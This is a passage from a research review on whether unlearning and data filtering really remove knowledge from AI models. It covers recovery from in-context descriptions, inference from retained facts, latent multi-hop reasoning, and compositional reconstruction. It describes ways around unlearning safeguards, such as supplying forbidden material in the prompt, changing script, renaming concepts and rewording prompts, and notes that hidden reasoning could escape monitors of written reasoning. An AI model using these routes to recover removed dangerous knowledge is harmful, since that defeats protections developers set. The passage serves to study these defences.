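If a model makes poor use of a grammar, the problem could lie in the model or the grammar. To find out which, Shaw and colleagues gave the same task to a linguist. They chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around northeast Nigeria but little text online. They digitized a 373-page grammar, extracted 2,001 sentence pairs from it, and had native speakers translate new English sentences as a standard for comparison.

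GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 chrF without help, 17.7 with a dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with a dictionary and the sentence pairs alone. The linguist, who had the dictionary and the grammar but no real knowledge of Kanuri, scored 19.3. Shaw and colleagues also had Kanuri speakers translate all the translations back into English, and asked an English speaker which version was closer in meaning to the original. On a scale where 100 means a translation was as likely to be chosen as a native speaker's, the model scored 21 with the whole grammar and 29 with the sentence pairs, and the linguist scored 27.

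So the person did not learn more from the book than the model did, which suggests that a grammar and a dictionary leave out much of what a speaker knows. The evidence is limited to one linguist and 102 sentences, and the differences between the three are within the margin of error. But it is a reason not to assume that a better reader could always recover a removed subject from a book about it.

Scores also depended on how difficult the test sentences were. With the same kinds of materials, GPT-4.1 scored far higher in Kalamang than in Kanuri, where the test sentences were longer and more complex. Even in Kanuri, it scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a language course. The Kalamang results may therefore overstate how well a model can use a newly described language.

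### When an explanation is enough

Other experiments show that models can learn from an explanation when it is short and precise. Even a rare language may share words with a common one, so Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, created languages to which a model could not have been exposed in any form. They replaced the letters in French and Latin using a secret code, with a different code for each test item. This made the words unrecognizable but kept the grammar regular.

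Marmonier and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the dictionary entries it needed, and in some runs added either the relevant passage of a grammar book or only the translated examples from that passage. Answers had to be exactly right, though a misplaced adjective still got some credit. When the model reasoned step by step about noun plurals, it got none right with the dictionary entries alone, 15% with the examples and 66% with the full passage. Much of the improvement therefore came from the passage's explanation. The researchers had deliberately included words that the examples did not cover, so the model often had to apply a rule.

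Accuracy fell quickly as the model had to combine more rules. It was 31% for the plural of a masculine noun with an adjective, 3% for a feminine noun with an adjective, and zero for phrases that also involved a complicated rule for participles. Training the model on worked solutions for other coded versions of French raised these scores to between 80% and 98%. But the model still got almost nothing right in coded Latin, so it had learned to apply certain kinds of rules and not grammar in general.

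Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, removed the example sentences altogether. They invented pairs of languages and described each pair with a list of double rules. A rule for English and Japanese, for instance, would put the verb before its object on the English side and after it on the Japanese side:

VP → ⟨V NP, NP V⟩.

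Other rules pair individual words, such as "open" with *akemasu*. The list defines both languages completely, so a reader who applies the rules correctly always gets the right translation. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the shortest lists and sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the list grew from 25 rules toward 10,000, and less sharply as the sentences grew from 3 words to 50.

The most common mistakes were picking the wrong word from the list, leaving a word untranslated and omitting words. A different word order in the target language made almost no difference, but GPT-5 never produced a correct sentence when the target language's words were written in Hebrew letters with vowel marks. Petty and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was keeping track of many rules over a long sentence.

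These results are compatible with those of Aycock and colleagues, who found no evidence that models used Kalamang explanations for translation but did not claim that models can't use explanations at all. Marmonier and colleagues gave the model the right passage, and Petty and colleagues wrote rules that needed no interpretation, whereas a reader of the Kalamang book has to find a few relevant passages in 500 pages written for linguists. The learners in Taşkesen's theory fail in a similar way, running out of steps before they reach a concept they could in principle derive.

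The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm is much more like a small formal grammar than like Kalamang. A few sentences can define its table and explain how the search uses it, in words that any model trained on computer science has learned. A model that had lost the algorithm could probably apply such a description at once.

### Do reasoning models read better?

Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which seems to help with translation in general. *M-GATE* (2026) compared 27 model configurations with and without added reasoning, and every one translated better with it. But those models were not learning a language from a book.

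In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested open models with a reasoning mode on two languages, Xibe from northwest China and Chintang from Nepal. The basic prompt contained dictionary entries for every word and all the grammar rules that applied to the sentence. The other prompt put the same rules in a step-by-step analysis that joined the words into phrases and the phrases into a sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in with meanings.

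Another language model scored the translations from 0 to 100. For Chintang, the step-by-step analysis raised the score of the largest model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, from 43 to 65, and the score of the smaller Qwen3-8B from 24 to 46. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write these analyses themselves, the models soon copied the format but often got the grammar wrong, and their translations improved little or got worse.

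The analyses came from sentences that experts had already annotated, and they showed the model which words belonged together. Working that out is a good part of understanding a sentence. So the models used grammar well once experts had done this difficult part, and a user trying to restore a removed subject would need the same kind of help.

Training can also make a model better at using the materials in its prompt. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a model with 4 billion weights dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages for several rare languages, and rewarded it for translations close to the correct ones. They then tested it with similar materials on five unrelated languages not included in this training. Its average chrF score rose from 18 before training to 27. Ordinary fine-tuning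 on the correct translations instead lowered the score to 9, apparently because the model learned the training languages and stopped relying on the prompt.

Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested versions of the model without some of the materials. The score for translation into Kalamang was 34.6 with everything, 33.2 without the grammar passages, 27.3 without the sentence pairs and 26.3 without the dictionary. The grammar again contributed least. However, the model received only the two grammar passages that shared the longest strings of characters with the sentence being translated, so the passages may often have been about something else.

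Newer models have since overtaken the small open models and GPT-5 that produced these results, so the results probably understate what the best current models could do with the Kalamang book. They also suggest that the protection unlearning provides can weaken over time, because a description that is too long or complicated for one model may be enough for its successor, even if the successor's training data leaves out the same things.

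### Unlearned models that cannot read the answer

The models in the tests so far had never learned the missing material. A model that has learned something and then gone through unlearning can behave very differently. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to two models that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU. They then asked the models questions about the forgotten authors, first without the answer in the prompt and then with it.

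In one case, the prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen had grown up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered Tokyo, and after RMU it produced meaningless syllables. Across the test, when the prompt supplied the answer, the six methods cut the smaller model's performance by 15.5% to 100%.

The way these methods work helps explain the damage. NPO's loss has no term to distinguish an answer learned in training from one given in the prompt. Under RMU, a passage that closely resembles a forget text can trigger the meaningless signal, and the model then loses the passage's content.

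Peng and colleagues add a third term to the forget and retain losses. For each forgotten question *q*, they pair the question with a passage *c* that contains the answer, and compare the new model's predictions with the original model's:

context loss = average of KL(*P*new(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *P*original(· | *q*, *c*)).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the original model, after reading the passage, gives "Karachi" a probability of 90% and all other words together 10%. A new model that gives 50% to each has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the new model gives "Karachi" 10%, the divergence rises to 1.76. Training to reduce this divergence pushes the new model to use the passage as the original did, while the forget loss still lowers the probability of the answer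 when there is no passage.

The table shows how another language model scored the answers, from 0 to 1, before and after Peng and colleagues added this term. The UNDIAL method trains the model toward adjusted probabilities for the forget texts rather than simply penalizing the old answers.

| Model and method | Without the answer in the prompt | With the answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
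| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The models regained nearly all of their ability to use a supplied answer. The new term barely affected forgetting with RMU, but with NPO both models forgot slightly less. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that there can be a trade-off and say developers who need strict removal may prefer to give the new term less weight.

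The main test used the same passages that the models had trained on, so the scores near 1 are a best case. Performance fell when Peng and colleagues buried the answer in a longer text or mixed it with contradictory statements, though it stayed well above that of ordinary unlearning. In one example, they described an author's family name, given name and middle name separately, and the repaired RMU model put the full name together. This is a small case of recovery from a description, but one example isn't enough to show how often it works.

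### Blocking a description also blocks reading

Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless but protected material, such as chapters of a copyrighted book or a person's own records. A company may have to remove these from a model's weights. The original RMU result is a defect for this purpose because an editor who owns the chapter should still be able to paste it in and ask for a summary.

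The developer Shumailov and colleagues describe, by contrast, wants a model that can't use forbidden knowledge even when a user supplies it. A model repaired in this way follows "do not recall, but do use what the user provides", which makes ununlearning possible. If the forbidden subject is a weapon, the developer might welcome a model that produces gibberish whenever a prompt mentions it. Researchers who filter dangerous texts out of the training data face the same conflict when a user later supplies those texts.

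The gibberish is unlikely to be a dependable defence, though. The unlearning methods in earlier experiments were so sensitive to form that changing the script was enough to get a forgotten answer in Hindi. A user could probably also get around RMU by describing the forbidden thing in unusual words or giving it a new name. To stop every such attempt, a developer would have to weaken the model's ability to understand definitions and combine familiar ideas, which it needs for almost everything else. In the animal example, the model would have to be unable to combine "big", "striped" and "cat" but still understand each one well enough to discuss zebras and house cats.

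Instead of removing a concept, developers can train the model to refuse requests about it. But Shumailov and colleagues note that when a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe and explains others, the user learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

The conflict is mild for Oakmoor's birthday. If she asks a company to delete it, the company can still let the model read the date in a letter a user pastes in, because that user already has the letter. With an algorithm or a weapon, a user may paste in a harmless specification and get back a working design. A rule that lets the model use anything in the prompt permits both, and the company cannot determine from the weights alone which users should be allowed to do this.

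## Inferring a removed fact from the facts that remain

Sometimes a user doesn't need to find a description of a removed fact elsewhere, because the model has kept other facts that imply it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach a conclusion without writing down any reasoning. The model can deduce the answer from a few facts it learned separately, or it can infer a pattern from many observations scattered over its training data. An editor can look for the particular premises that a deduction needs, but a pattern inferred from many observations may not depend on any one document.

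### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, defined a standard for blocking deduction. Let *K* be the facts that a model holds, *R* a set of rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything that follows from those facts by those rules. Suppose that unlearning removes the facts in *U*. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* if

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

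which means that the target does not follow from what is left.

In one example, about an invented family, the fact to be removed is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also holds "Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross" and "Camila's husband is Xavier Ross", and one of the inference rules is that a husband's child is also his wife's child. This rule fails for stepchildren, so in real life the inference would be a good guess rather than a proof. Anyone who can get both facts about Xavier out of the model can work out the removed fact, whether or not the model can.

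To see what an editor would have to remove, suppose that the model also holds three more facts: Wyatt's mother is Camila, Wyatt's sister is Zoe, and Camila's child is Zoe. Other rules in the set lead from "mother" to "child" and from one sibling to another. The target now follows from the statement about Wyatt's mother, from the two facts about Xavier, and from the two facts about Zoe. Blocking every route means removing the target, the statement about Wyatt's mother, and one of these pairs:

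- Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Wyatt's sister is Zoe.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Camila's child is Zoe.
- Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's sister is Zoe.
- Camila's husband is Xavier, and Camila's child is Zoe.

That gives four minimal sets of four facts each. Each set is minimal because restoring any one of its facts would let the target be inferred again. This is Hansson's kernel contraction, with a model's facts in place of a belief base. The sets can grow quickly, because a removed premise may follow from other facts, which then have to be removed too. Wu and colleagues found that forgetting a single fact could require removing more than ten. For over half of the facts in their data, an algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

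They measured success by comparing the facts a model had lost with the minimal set that it came closest to losing completely:

recall = largest value of |*U* ∩ *M*| / |*M*| over all minimal sets *M*.

A second measure, accuracy, reflects collateral loss. It is the share of facts outside that set that the model still answers correctly. If a model loses the target and the statements about Wyatt's mother and father, its recall is 3/4, but the two facts about Zoe still imply the target. Any recall below 1 leaves at least one way to derive the target, so a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard.

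The methods of 2024 could not meet even that standard without losing many other facts. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time, and checked the results against 48 rules. When only the target itself had to be removed, gradient ascent did little other damage. But no method reached an average recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% at that recall, a loss of roughly 160 other facts for each target. With NPO, the smaller GPT2-XL kept only 53%.

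The damage was greatest close to the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A test that leaves out facts close to the target can therefore miss much of the damage. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a later benchmark with chains of two and three steps, draws its retain set from relations that have nothing to do with the target, so that set cannot measure this damage.

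### Finding the supporting facts and severing them

The methods that Wu and colleagues tested trained only on the target, so any supporting facts disappeared by accident. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the supporting facts before unlearning anything. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. Search: starting from one person in the target fact, ask the model for related facts and follow the connections until they reach the other person. A tool called the Jacobian lens also decodes names from the model's middle layers, which adds people whom the model did not mention in its answer.
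2. Select: use another language model to discard chains that don't support the target. Then use multiple-choice questions to find out which of the remaining facts the model holds, and how confidently.
3. Sever: find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, counting the model's confidence in a fact as its cost. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to that set and the target together.

In the Harry Potter books, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from Arthur being the father of both, and also from Molly being the mother of both. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 and 0.7 for Molly. The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal blocks both derivations. Here it consists of the two facts about Ginny, which total 1.3. The model should then forget who Ginny's parents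 are but still know Ron's. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly because every derivation here is a path between two people, which isn't true of kernels in general.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, had learned in pretraining, which makes the test more realistic than one with facts from fine-tuning. They compared DUMIC with unlearning only the target and with unlearning every supporting fact the search found. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first scores how thoroughly unlearning broke the supporting chains, with 100 for a complete break. The second is the percentage of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

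| Model and method | Target only | All supporting facts | Cheapest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 79.9 / 88.5 | 96.3 / 70.7 | 92.6 / 74.5 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain term | 55.5 / 94.8 | 94.7 / 61.3 | 88.3 / 89.1 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 55.2 / 88.8 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 90.5 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain term | 38.7 / 92.6 | 99.9 / 19.6 | 58.3 / 84.4 |

Gemma's perfect score comes from a ruined model that also scored zero on a test of general reasoning. The minimum cut avoided this collapse and still broke more chains than unlearning the target alone. Across the study's five unlearning methods, it changed between 11% and 26% of the nearby answers in Qwen and between 5% and 16% in Gemma. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, but Gemma's reasoning score fell from 81% to between 59% and 74%.

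These figures don't count the knowledge that the method removes on purpose. The nearby facts exclude everything in the supporting chains, so a model would lose no points for forgetting who Ginny's parents were.

A cut can break only the chains the search has found. For Gemma, the search kept 1,376 chains, while a knowledge graph the researchers had built from the books yielded 2,794. Adding targets weakened the method, lowering Qwen's average score for breaking chains from 99 with 50 targets to 92 with 100 and 73 with 200. The method also depended on retraining all the weights. With LoRA, which uses less computation by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, Qwen's score with NPO fell from 93 to 34.

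The scores come from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, and the evaluation did not include a relearning test. Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovers most of the removed facts that a model had learned in pretraining. If retraining restored one of the removed supporting facts, the chain of inference through that fact would be complete again.

### Using a removed fact as a premise

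Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, ran the test in the opposite direction by making a model forget a fact and then asking about something that follows from it. For example, Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, which is in Europe. After the model had unlearned his citizenship, they could ask on which continent he had been a citizen, without mentioning France. A model that answers "Europe" is probably still using the fact it was supposed to lose. A correct answer therefore points to suppression, whereas the family example is about rederivation.

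Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains like this one. Qian and colleagues wrote questions for six forms of inference and tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The table shows how much two of the methods reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

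| Question | What the model has to do | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 71.9 | 59.0 |
| Chain | Follow one fact to another | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| Rule | Apply a general rule to one case | 63.0 | 52.7 |
| Alias | Carry a property over to another name for the same thing | 59.9 | 39.8 |
| Shared property | Find what two things have in common, such as both being owls | 44.3 | 69.4 |
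| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 31.4 | 34.9 |
| Backward | Reject a condition because its consequence is false | 26.8 | 27.6 |

After NPO, the model kept about 39% of its original accuracy on chain questions but 69% on elimination questions. A benchmark with only chain questions would have made the forgetting look much more thorough than it was. But the methods did not all fail on the same type of question. In the same model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on backward questions by 88.6%, while a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words raised it by 43.9%.

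Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing. Even a model that remembers nothing can guess better after ruling out alternatives, and the measure does not correct for this. General damage to the model lowers accuracy, because a model that reasons worse will fail more of the indirect questions regardless of what it remembers. With facts from the online database Wikidata, one method cut Llama's accuracy on the forgotten material by 93% but also halved its score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99% of the reasoning score but left much of the material recoverable.

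### Whether the model can join the facts itself

A person who extracts two premises from a model can do the deduction on paper, so the model's inability to combine them is not much protection. It still matters whether the model can combine them internally. If it can, it may give the answer to someone who would not have known which premises to ask for, and a developer who monitors its written reasoning would see nothing unusual.

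Models used to be poor at inferring a fact from others they had learned. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models could state each of two facts but failed questions that needed both. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. When the models had to answer immediately, they could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one was a real fact from pretraining. They did well on the invented facts too when they could write out the steps. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models that had seen only "*a* < *b*" and "*b* < *c*" in training mostly judged "*a* < *c*" better than chance, but not consistently.

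Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, so they had to get from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon without writing anything down. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly, along with 34% of three-step questions, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's two-step score rose from 46% to 60% when Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after the question. He had to work around Gemini's reasoning mode because he could not switch it off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. However, developers have since released more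 capable models, which may score higher.

These results suggest that unlearning experiments with invented facts may understate how well a model can infer a removed fact. Models learn invented facts through fine-tuning, and they may combine those facts less easily than facts from pretraining.

### Finding Paris from a list of distances

In all these cases, a few premises implied the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when the evidence is spread over thousands of documents, each of which reveals little. They worried that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough hints for the model to infer it.

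The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city. Every statement gave only the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance usually leaves only one. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city and added noise to the distances.

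They then asked the model which city, country or local food went with each code. These questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data, and the model had to answer with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to choose a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

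A model might do fairly well by learning only that the answer is usually one of five cities. As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues checked how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the other codes. A model that always named one of the five cities but could not match codes to cities would score 20%. They also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5. It did no better than the baseline at identifying the cities, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training rather than recalling distances and calculating the answer when asked. The comparison is not a fair test of prompting in general, because the model could not reason step by step.

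Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden information:

- Coins: the model saw only the results of individual flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the bias accurately, but the probabilities they gave to the two options were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly.
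- Functions: the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names, such as one that turned 19 into 6. It could often write out the definition, here "divide by 3 and round down", and could also run functions in reverse. It had trouble with functions that both multiply and add.
- Mixtures of functions: each example came from one of two functions, with no names to tell them apart. The model beat the baseline at identifying the pair but was usually wrong.
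- Parity: the model saw whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. It gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. For coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better at the training task itself, so it seems to be better at drawing the inference. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

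Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. When they used LoRA to adjust every layer, the model learned the training task but could hardly answer any of the new questions. When they adjusted a single layer, the model succeeded with functions and, to a lesser extent, with cities. They found that this adjustment amounted to adding nearly the same list of numbers to the model's activations each time. They hypothesize that the model already represents the concept and that training only finds a direction that points to it.

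The clearest support comes from another task, in which the model learned to prefer safe options from training that never used words like "safe". The direction it learned promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages. For cities and functions, the directions had no readable meaning and differed from one training run to the next.

### Evidence without a premise to cut

An editor can break a deduction by removing one of its premises, but can't block an inference from many coin flips by removing one flip. If a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8, a single head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The conclusion doesn't depend on any particular flip. Deleting half of the flips weakens the evidence, but a reader who started with thousands could still tell which probability is right with almost as much confidence.

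Even an arbitrary fact can be inferred in this way. Suppose that one article gives Ruth Oakmoor's age as 39 on 28 February 2001 and another gives it as 40 on 1 April. Neither mentions her birthday, but together they narrow it to 32 possible dates. A few more remarks about her age would narrow it further. An editor who searched for her date of birth would find none of these articles. Filters for training data can miss such hints in the same way. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, sends only documents that contain blocked terms to a classifier, and a harmless hint may contain none.

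How serious this is depends on how many hints a model needs to infer the removed fact. In principle, a handful of distances would locate Paris, but Treutlein and colleagues supplied thousands and did not look for the smallest number that worked. If models need anywhere near that many, an editor could make the fact much harder to infer by removing many of the hints, without finding all of them.

The experiments also made the inference easier than it would be in a real body of text. The fine-tuning data covered a single task, and every hint about the same city was marked with the same code. Real hints use different words and are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. The models did poorly on mixtures of functions, which had no such labels, and this suggests that the labels matter. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences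 that would pose a safety risk, although they added that the variety of real training data might help as well as hinder. Those models are now several generations old, so these doubts are weak evidence about what current models can do.

A more basic limit is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, including its country, food and landmarks. It had to infer that "City 50337" was another name for Paris. If Wang, Engels and colleagues are right, the later training only connected a new name to an old concept. A developer who removes a concept hopes to leave nothing for a new name to connect to. The function experiments are slightly stronger evidence, since models learned to state functions such as "add 883" that had probably been rare in their earlier training, though these functions still consist of familiar operations and numbers.

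Wu and colleagues invented the families in their examples partly because real collections of facts were too patchy, with one country listed as the neighbour of another but not the reverse. They could also write down all the rules for these families. But outside such toy examples, nobody has a complete list of the rules by which a capable reader might deduce a scientific result, and many of the premises are general knowledge that a model needs for other tasks.

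Scattered evidence may help less with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm than the function experiments suggest. A model that saw millions of texts and patterns with their lists of matches could infer what a search program does. But the slow method finds the same matches, so the model could not learn from these examples how the fast one works. It would need hints about the procedure, such as running times or the contents of the table, or it would have to construct the method from what it already knows about strings.

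## Building a missing concept from its parts

A model that constructs an algorithm from what it has learned about strings has to combine familiar pieces in a way that may not appear in its training data. Researchers call the ability to handle such new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. It differs from deducing a fact from retained facts that imply it.

Suppose that an image generator, a model that draws pictures to match written requests, learns from pictures of coloured shapes. The training data contain seven of the nine possible combinations:

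| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | seen | seen | seen |
| Square | seen | seen | never seen |
| Triangle | seen | never seen | seen |

Suppose an image model is trained on pictures of blue things and pictures of triangles, but never on a picture of a blue triangle. It can still draw one if it learned colour and shape separately, but not if it learned each kind of picture only as a whole. A developer who deletes every blue triangle from the training data creates the same gap, and the deletion removes the concept only if the model can't combine the colour and shape it learned from other pictures.

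A model can't recover arbitrary facts by combining their parts. In a grid of novelists and dates, it could pair Ruth Oakmoor with any date, and the rest of the grid would give no evidence for which date is correct.

### What networks could and could not combine

Neural networks used to be bad at combining familiar parts in new ways. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested them on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands paired with the actions they call for. For example, "walk twice" is paired with two walking steps. When they split the commands randomly between training and testing, their networks got over 99% right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, along with many longer commands that used "walk", "run" and "look". Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice", but the best network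 got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also mostly failed on commands that needed more actions than any in training.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni got a standard network to pass the "jump" test by training it on a long series of small invented languages, as described in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). A word such as "dax" might mean a red circle in one language and something else in the next. For each language, the network saw a few worked examples and had to interpret new combinations. Memorizing what "dax" meant didn't help, so the network had to learn how to combine words. It did about as well as people on a similar task, and its error rate on the SCAN test with new words was below 1%. However, it got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in its training.

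By then, large language models had overcome the problem with length. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones. The model then solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the long commands. SCAN is no longer evidence that networks cannot combine what they know, but it is still good evidence that this ability depends on training and prompting.

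Models continued to struggle with long chains of steps. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and almost never got two four-digit numbers right. GPT-4 could do each step, since long multiplication needs only small products, carrying and adding. The researchers argued that models often match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training, and that errors build up along the chain. If each step has a 98% chance of success and mistakes go uncorrected, a 50-step chain succeeds only about 36% of the time.

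This limit has moved a long way. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a very small model to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy by first showing it the written steps, then gradually removing them. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 张 (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that an AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. Unnoticed errors still multiply, but a model that can run its code or check its proof can go back and fix a bad step.

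### Why deletion gets weaker as the parts get better

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues measured how the ability to combine concepts develops during training. They trained small image generators on pictures with a shape, a colour and a size, each with two possible values. The models trained on four of the eight combinations: a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. If the starting picture is a large red circle, the others are a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle. The test pictures then include a small blue triangle, which differs from the starting picture in all three attributes.

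The models learned to draw combinations closer to the training pictures first. Their ability on a new combination was roughly the product of their abilities on its parts:

*P*(combination) ≈ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

One weak attribute keeps the product low, so the ability to draw a small blue triangle stayed near zero for much of training, then rose steeply when the last attribute improved. The ability would have seemed to appear suddenly to anyone who tested only the combination.

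Suppose a concept has four parts and the model handles each correctly with probability 0.9. It then gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If the probability for each part rises to 0.99, the probability of getting all four right rises to 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. With ten parts, the same improvement raises the probability of getting them all right from 0.35 to 0.90.

Removing only the combination does not change these factors. The deletion protects only to the extent that the model handles the parts poorly, so the same deletion protects less in a better model. A user who can tell a good result from a bad one can also try several times. At a success rate of 0.66 per attempt, the probability of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.34³ ≈ 0.96, the same as for one attempt with the better parts.

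Removing a part works much better. If three parts stay at 0.99 and one drops to 0.1, the combination drops to about 0.10. But if each of the four parts comes in ten varieties, such as ten colours and ten shapes, they form 10,000 combinations, and removing one colour to prevent a single combination spoils all 1,000 that use it. Shumailov and colleagues ran into this problem with "striped", which tigers share with zebras. The problem would be worse for hacking, because that ability arises largely from ordinary coding data.

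The product rule comes from simple pictures, and it assumes that errors in the parts are independent and that knowing the parts is enough. Knowing the parts is enough to colour a triangle blue, but the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm also needs the insight that the pattern can be compared with itself in advance. One could count this insight as another factor in the product, and it might be by far the smallest.

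### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers of image generators have tried to remove concepts such as nudity or a living artist's style. As with language models, they usually edit the finished model instead of retraining it from scratch. This editing is called concept erasure. Some methods train the model to avoid a concept when a prompt names it. Others change the parts of the model that connect words to regions of the picture.

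Erasure that depends on particular prompts can fail when the prompt is reworded, as it did in language models. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), prompts that are related in meaning but use different words can bring an erased concept back. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a method called SPM had erased "Van Gogh style" from a generator, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. *The Starry Night* is one of his most famous pictures, so the prompt works almost as another name for the style. This is closer to a paraphrase than to building the style from brushstrokes and colours. Okawa and colleagues provide better evidence about building a concept from parts, since their generators drew combinations that no training picture had shown.

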